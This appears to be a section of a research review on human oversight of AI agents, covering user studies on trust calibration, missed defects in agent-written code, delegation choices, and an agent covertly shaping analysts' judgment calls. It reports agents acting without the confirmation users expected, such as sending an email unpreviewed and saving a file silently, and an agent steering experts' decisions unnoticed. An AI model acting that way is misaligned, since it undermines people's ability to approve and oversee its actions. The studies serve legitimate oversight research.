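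### Models in place of participants

An annotator's job is to supply the right answer, while a participant in a user study shows what people notice, want and accept, including their mistakes. A model could therefore do well as an annotator but poorly as a substitute for study participants.

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to replace study participants with AI agents. Forty people each did two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, and added a product to the basket without paying. The researchers then created a "digital twin" of each person by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a description of their background, shopping habits and personality. The twins did the same tasks in a real browser and filled in the same questionnaire.

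The twins' F1 score of 0.9 for matching people on whether to buy shows almost nothing about how well they imitated anyone. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. Every participant chose a product, so a twin that always bought something would have scored 1, which is the same problem as with the always-yes judge.

The twins matched people poorly in more specific comparisons. A person and their twin chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. Twins clicked on more recommendations than people did and asked more of the follow-up questions that Rufus suggested. Their sequences of actions also had little in common with those of the people they imitated.

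The twins were also less satisfied with their choices, averaging 3.97 out of 5 compared with 4.5 for people. (One passage in the paper describes the twins as the more positive group, but the averages show the opposite.) Yet in their written comments, the twins praised Rufus as efficient and well organised and rarely complained, whereas people reported that it had got their gender wrong or showed too few products at once. A designer who relied on the twins would have seen a lower score but learned little about what to fix. Sun and colleagues recommend treating such results as early signals and keeping people in the evaluation.

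Rufus is a chatbot, so its users weren't supervising an agent that operated their screen. A model that stands in for people in a study of supervision would have to miss the errors that people miss. The BLIND-ACT judge would be unsuitable because it is given notes on what to look for, though these make it useful for labelling runs. Researchers could test a stand-in by giving it recordings that participants have already judged and comparing which errors it missed with which errors they missed. A similar detection rate wouldn't be enough, because the model might catch different errors. For example, it might detect an estimated ticket price that people overlook but miss an odd click that would have made them stop the run.

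## Whether trust and confidence follow the agent's reliability

A user who has watched an agent do a few jobs forms an opinion of it, and that opinion affects what she hands over next and how closely she checks. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied whether people trust an agent as a whole or trust it differently from task to task. Twenty computer-science undergraduates gave OpenClaw five everyday jobs, always in the same order. The agent had folders of invented documents, file tools and a test email account. After each job, the students rated it from 1 to 5 on several scales, including these three:

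| Task, in order | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers compared the trust ratings with a Friedman test, which ranks each person's ratings across the tasks and asks whether some tasks rank consistently higher than others. The p-value was 0.003. Kendall's $W$ shows how far the students agreed on the ranking, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With $n$ people and $k$ tasks,

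$$W = \frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)} = \frac{16.08}{20 \times 4} \approx 0.20,$$

where $\chi^2$ is the test statistic. Trust therefore probably did differ between tasks, but the students agreed only loosely on the order. They agreed more about when they wanted to approve the agent's actions ($W$ = 0.44).

The students' wish to approve scored 4.65 on the email task and at most 2.85 on the others, which is evidence that they saw email differently. Email was also the only task where the wish to approve scored higher than trust, but this is much weaker evidence because the two ratings measure different things.

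### An email sent without a preview

OpenClaw wrote the email and sent it without first showing the student a draft. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. One admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still expected it to stop before sending: "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context."

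Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without her explicit permission. This differs from disappointment with a bad result, and better writing wouldn't prevent it.

The students had been told to have the agent send the email, so "without permission" seems to mean that they wanted to approve the text first. The email task also had the lowest success rating of the five, so some of the drop in trust may reflect a weaker result.

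The researchers think the drop occurred because the user couldn't undo the action and another person would see it, not because the stakes were high. The assignment check had higher stakes, they note, but trust was normal. In that task, the agent only identified the right file, and the student could look at it before submitting anything. A simpler reading is that students wanted to approve actions the agent took on their behalf, but not its advice. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

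Trust recovered on the next task, so the email incident didn't noticeably damage the students' opinion of the agent in general. Perhaps it should have, since the incident had shown them that the agent acts without asking, which could affect tasks other than email. Two tasks later, OpenClaw saved a schedule file without mentioning it, and eight students were surprised.

### Why differing trust isn't yet calibrated trust

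We can't tell whether the students' trust matched OpenClaw's reliability, because the researchers report only the students' own ratings of success, not how often OpenClaw did each task properly. A student who didn't notice that the agent had picked the wrong version of an assignment could have rated the task's success 5 out of 5.

People can want to approve an agent's actions even when they expect it to succeed. Someone may think an agent writes excellent emails and still want to read them before they go out under her name.

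Trust can also be right on average and still be useless for deciding what to check. Suppose an agent gets opening hours right 95% of the time and calendar dates right 60% of the time. A user expects 80% for opening hours and 75% for dates. Her average expectation, 77.5%, exactly matches the agent's average, but she barely distinguishes between the tasks. If $t$ is her expectation and $r$ is the measured reliability, one can express how well her trust tracks the difference as

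$$\text{Tracking} = \frac{t_{\text{hours}} - t_{\text{dates}}}{r_{\text{hours}} - r_{\text{dates}}} = \frac{80 - 75}{95 - 60} \approx 0.14.$$

A value of 1 would mean that her trust fell as much as the agent's reliability did, and 0 would mean that her trust didn't change. Lee and See used the term "resolution" for how well a person's trust reflects differences in capability.

### High confidence in faulty code

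Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects in the work, so they knew which of it was faulty. Before doing so, they interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output with little checking. People said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the system had been doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Another started checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Several realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. People can't report lapses they never notice, so the interviews may have missed some.

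In the main study, 36 people each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and visibly failed a check in the other two, with a comment explaining the problem. The code had to pass this check before participants could hand in their work, and the researchers told them that it covered only basic functions.

The researchers distinguish oversight by behaviour, effect and people's own perception, and the results for the silent defects differed across the three. People did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of 71 tasks, but they repaired only 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

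One task shows how people could check and still miss the defect. The agent wrote code to add up gym members' charges, and the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't necessarily expose this, and neither did asking the agent to check its own work. Entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should then be zero. Across all the silent defects, participants got this far:

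| Furthest point reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory check | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't repair it | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 28 |

People's confidence was a poor guide to which tasks had gone well. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 when they repaired the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. In the second, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. The refund task had both the highest repair rate (9 of 12) and the highest confidence (4.50), so confidence wasn't completely unrelated to difficulty. But confidence averaged 4.08 in a task about merging class times, where only 1 of 12 people repaired the defect, and 3.83 in one about removing duplicate labels, where 6 of 12 did.

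High confidence may have been reasonable. If participants fixed every visible failure and left the correct code alone, about 80% of the tasks they handed in were right (171 of 214). Someone who felt fairly confident every time would then have judged her overall success reasonably well, but would not have known which tasks were wrong.

Participants repaired more silent defects in the second round, after seeing their first results, but their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed (from 4.17 to 4.09). They became less overconfident because their checking improved.

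Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for repaired defects and 3.49 for the rest. The 16 people who repaired one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they repaired. Participants gave these ratings afterwards, though, so finding a bug may have made them feel thorough. The researchers could also learn little from a high rating unless it was high for that particular person.

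After adjusting for time on task and other factors, people who fixated more often than usual had 1.67 times the odds of repairing the defect, but the interval (0.87 to 3.22) includes no effect. Gaze therefore didn't provide an alternative to self-reports.

Dissanayake and colleagues also measured how often people repaired silent defects after a visible failure. People repaired 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between. This suggests that a single success can undo the caution a failure produces, though the second figure comes from only six people. If that figure is right, people were reacting more to the agent's latest performance than to its record.

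### What may carry over from code to screens

The repair rates won't carry over to agents that operate a computer, because they varied so much even between six coding tasks. The typing patterns won't either, because someone watching an agent click may not touch the keyboard at all.

The gap between confidence and detection is more likely to apply to computer-use agents. Magentic-UI is one such agent, and its new interface seemed to make people more confident when they missed errors. The difference between checking something and checking the right thing should also apply. For example, a user can open a confirmation email and read the museum's name and the price, but never look at the date. The agent's "done" then plays much the same role for her as the passing check did for the programmers.

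Screens could make some errors easier to catch, because anyone can recognise a wrong date. Other errors will be harder to catch because the action can't be repeated as a check. A programmer can rerun code with a charge and a refund, but a user can't test the purchase of a non-refundable ticket that way.

In the coding study, beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but the less experienced were not correspondingly less confident. Knowledge of the task may matter as much when an agent operates a computer, in which case people would be most at risk from its mistakes when they give it work they couldn't do themselves.

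### Trusting an answer and handing over the next task

People's confidence in a piece of work still doesn't determine what they do with the agent. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked 56 engineering students to judge an AI's answers to seven questions about short videos, such as what a person did after holding a blanket. The AI did not operate a computer. After each answer, the students rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4 and said whether, on a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the result, or delegate fully.

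| Trust rating | Reject | Use and verify | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 32 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 |

When a student's trust was one point above her own average, her odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high. But students kept some control in 79.3% of the cases where they rated their trust 3 or 4. Even at the highest rating, more chose to verify than to delegate fully.

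This is often sensible. Checking is worthwhile when

$$p \times d \times L > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance of an error, $d$ the chance that the check finds it, $L$ the loss it would cause and $c$ the cost of checking. Suppose an agent is wrong 5% of the time, a check finds 80% of its errors, and a minute of the user's time is worth 50 cents. A one-minute check of a €24 ticket saves 96 cents on average, so it pays. For opening hours, where a mistake might cost her €5 in bus fares, it saves only 20 cents. She can trust the agent equally in both cases and still be right to check one and not the other. A researcher who treats every check as a sign of distrust would misread her.

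The students also tended to choose stronger forms of delegation as the questions went on, but their trust showed no such trend. The odds of choosing a stronger form rose by a factor of 1.22 with each further question, or about 3.3 from the first question to the seventh, though the interval is wide (roughly 1.1 to 9.3). The students may have grown comfortable with the system or become tired.

The students had only seven questions, over about 15 minutes, in which to judge reliability, and they only stated what they would do. Because verifying takes longer than saying "I would verify", people probably check less than these answers suggest.

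The study's data may also contain better evidence on calibration than its published results. Some students saw correct answers taken from the benchmark, and others saw answers with deliberate errors. The group that saw errors was less willing to delegate, even allowing for their trust ratings, but it had only 13 people. Chiatti and colleagues do not report whether trust was higher after correct answers than after wrong ones, but they have published the anonymous data, so other researchers could check.

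### When the agent supplies the standard

Each measure of calibration so far has assumed that someone can say which results are correct. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), which Anthropic published in October 2026, looked at decisions with two defensible answers. Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), starts from the common assumption that the agent does the work while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

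Fifty professional analysts used the coding agent Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. They had to choose a measure of productivity, a method of comparison, which farms to include and how to weight the data. One choice, according to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), was between yield per hectare and yield per dollar spent. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The participants didn't know this. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

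Without any influence, analysts would have agreed with the agent half of the time, whatever their own preferences. If a share $q$ of them would choose option A anyway, and the coin assigns A to half of the agents, the expected agreement is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The analysts' choices actually matched the agent's 86% of the time. According to the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, the figure ranged from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for the measure of productivity. The agent determined fewer of the decisions than that, because some analysts would have chosen the same option anyway. If a share $s$ of choices followed the agent and the others matched it half the time, then $s + (1-s)/2 = 0.86$, which gives $s = 0.72$, the same as the effect of 72 percentage points that the researchers report.

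The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent favoured the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when it didn't. The Italian site TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this effect missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the main analysis (p = 0.069). But analysts base their recommendations on numbers that depend on their earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

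When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Mediafax adds that analysts who had followed the agent closely were about as confident as the others.

TecnoAndroid fairly objects that accepting a sound argument isn't the same as giving up one's independence. None of the options was wrong, and people often take advice from colleagues. The agent may also have improved the work where there were right answers. Three of the 50 analysts made serious methodological errors, compared with six of 11 others who chose to work without an agent, although those 11 had less experience on average. The researchers also made the agent's preferences stronger than they would normally be, and they registered their analysis plan only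 after the first 17 participants had started. Still, chance shouldn't decide how to measure a harvest, and an equally honest agent with the opposite preference would have persuaded many of the same people to take the opposite view.

An analyst who has adopted yield per hectare on the agent's advice can carefully check its calculations, find them correct, and conclude that it did well. But her check can't show that another measure would have suited the cooperative better, because the agent helped choose the standard she checks against. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on over-reliance normally assumes that a right answer exists. Without one, researchers can measure how much an agent influenced someone's choice, but can't count that influence as an error.

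Computer-use agents may do the same with less argument. If a user asks for an afternoon ticket and the agent offers one for 12:30, she may accept that 12:30 counts as afternoon. If she had written down "after lunch, and refundable" before seeing the offer, she could notice that she was about to lower her standard. Herdağdelen and colleagues similarly suggest asking experts for their opinion before the agent recommends anything, or having the agent argue for both options. Neither fully solves the problem, because people often work out what they want as they go. An analyst who has no view yet has nothing to write down and may be the easiest to persuade.

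### A test of calibrated trust

To test whether trust follows reliability, researchers would first need to measure how often the agent succeeds, by running each kind of task many times and checking the state of the computer after each run. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, its 90% success rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the margin is about 6 points.

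A study of whether trust follows reliability would have to vary the agent's reliability independently of the stakes. If the agent is reliable at reading and unreliable at paying, a participant who worries about every payment will seem to trust the agent appropriately without having learned anything about it. The study therefore needs reliable and unreliable agents for both reversible and irreversible tasks, and participants who don't know in advance which agents are reliable. Some failures must also produce no error message, because otherwise the study would mostly measure whether participants can read error messages.

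To learn how reliable the agent is, participants would also need to see it do each kind of task several times, in varied order and probably over several days. Changing the agent's reliability halfway through, as a software update might, would show whether trust changes too.

The wording of the question also affects whether researchers can compare trust with reliability. If they ask "In how many of the next ten bookings will the agent get the date right?", they can compare the answer with the measured rate, whereas "How much do you trust this agent?" has no obvious right answer. Researchers should ask before participants see the result, and have them write down what would count as a good result before the agent can suggest it.

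Researchers should record what people do when checking takes time and errors cost them money. Chiatti and colleagues propose logging how much of the task a person hands over, what she inspects afterwards and whether she takes back control when something goes wrong. Unlike a trust rating or a total number of checks, this log shows whether she checks where it is most useful.

| Study | How researchers knew what was correct | What people rated | Main thing missing |
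|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Results of simulated tasks | Trust in each plan and result | Repeated experience of each task |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, study 3 | Known answers to web questions | Confidence in each verdict | Trust in the agent for future tasks |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Planted defects in code | Confidence in the finished work | Agents of differing reliability |
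| Chiatti and colleagues | Known answers about videos | Trust and intended delegation | Actual delegation |
| Pochampally and colleagues | Not reported | Trust in each of five tasks | Measured reliability |

He and colleagues' *Plan-Then-Execute* has the design closest to a test of whether trust follows reliability. Without help from users, its agent succeeded in anywhere from none to nearly all of the runs, depending on the task, and participants said whether they trusted each plan before it ran. But they saw each task only once, so they had to judge a plan by reading it and couldn't learn from the agent's record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used the most relevant material, since they studied real errors by an agent that operated a browser. Running the *Plan-Then-Execute* design on live websites, with repeated tasks and a price for checking, would supply most of the missing evidence.
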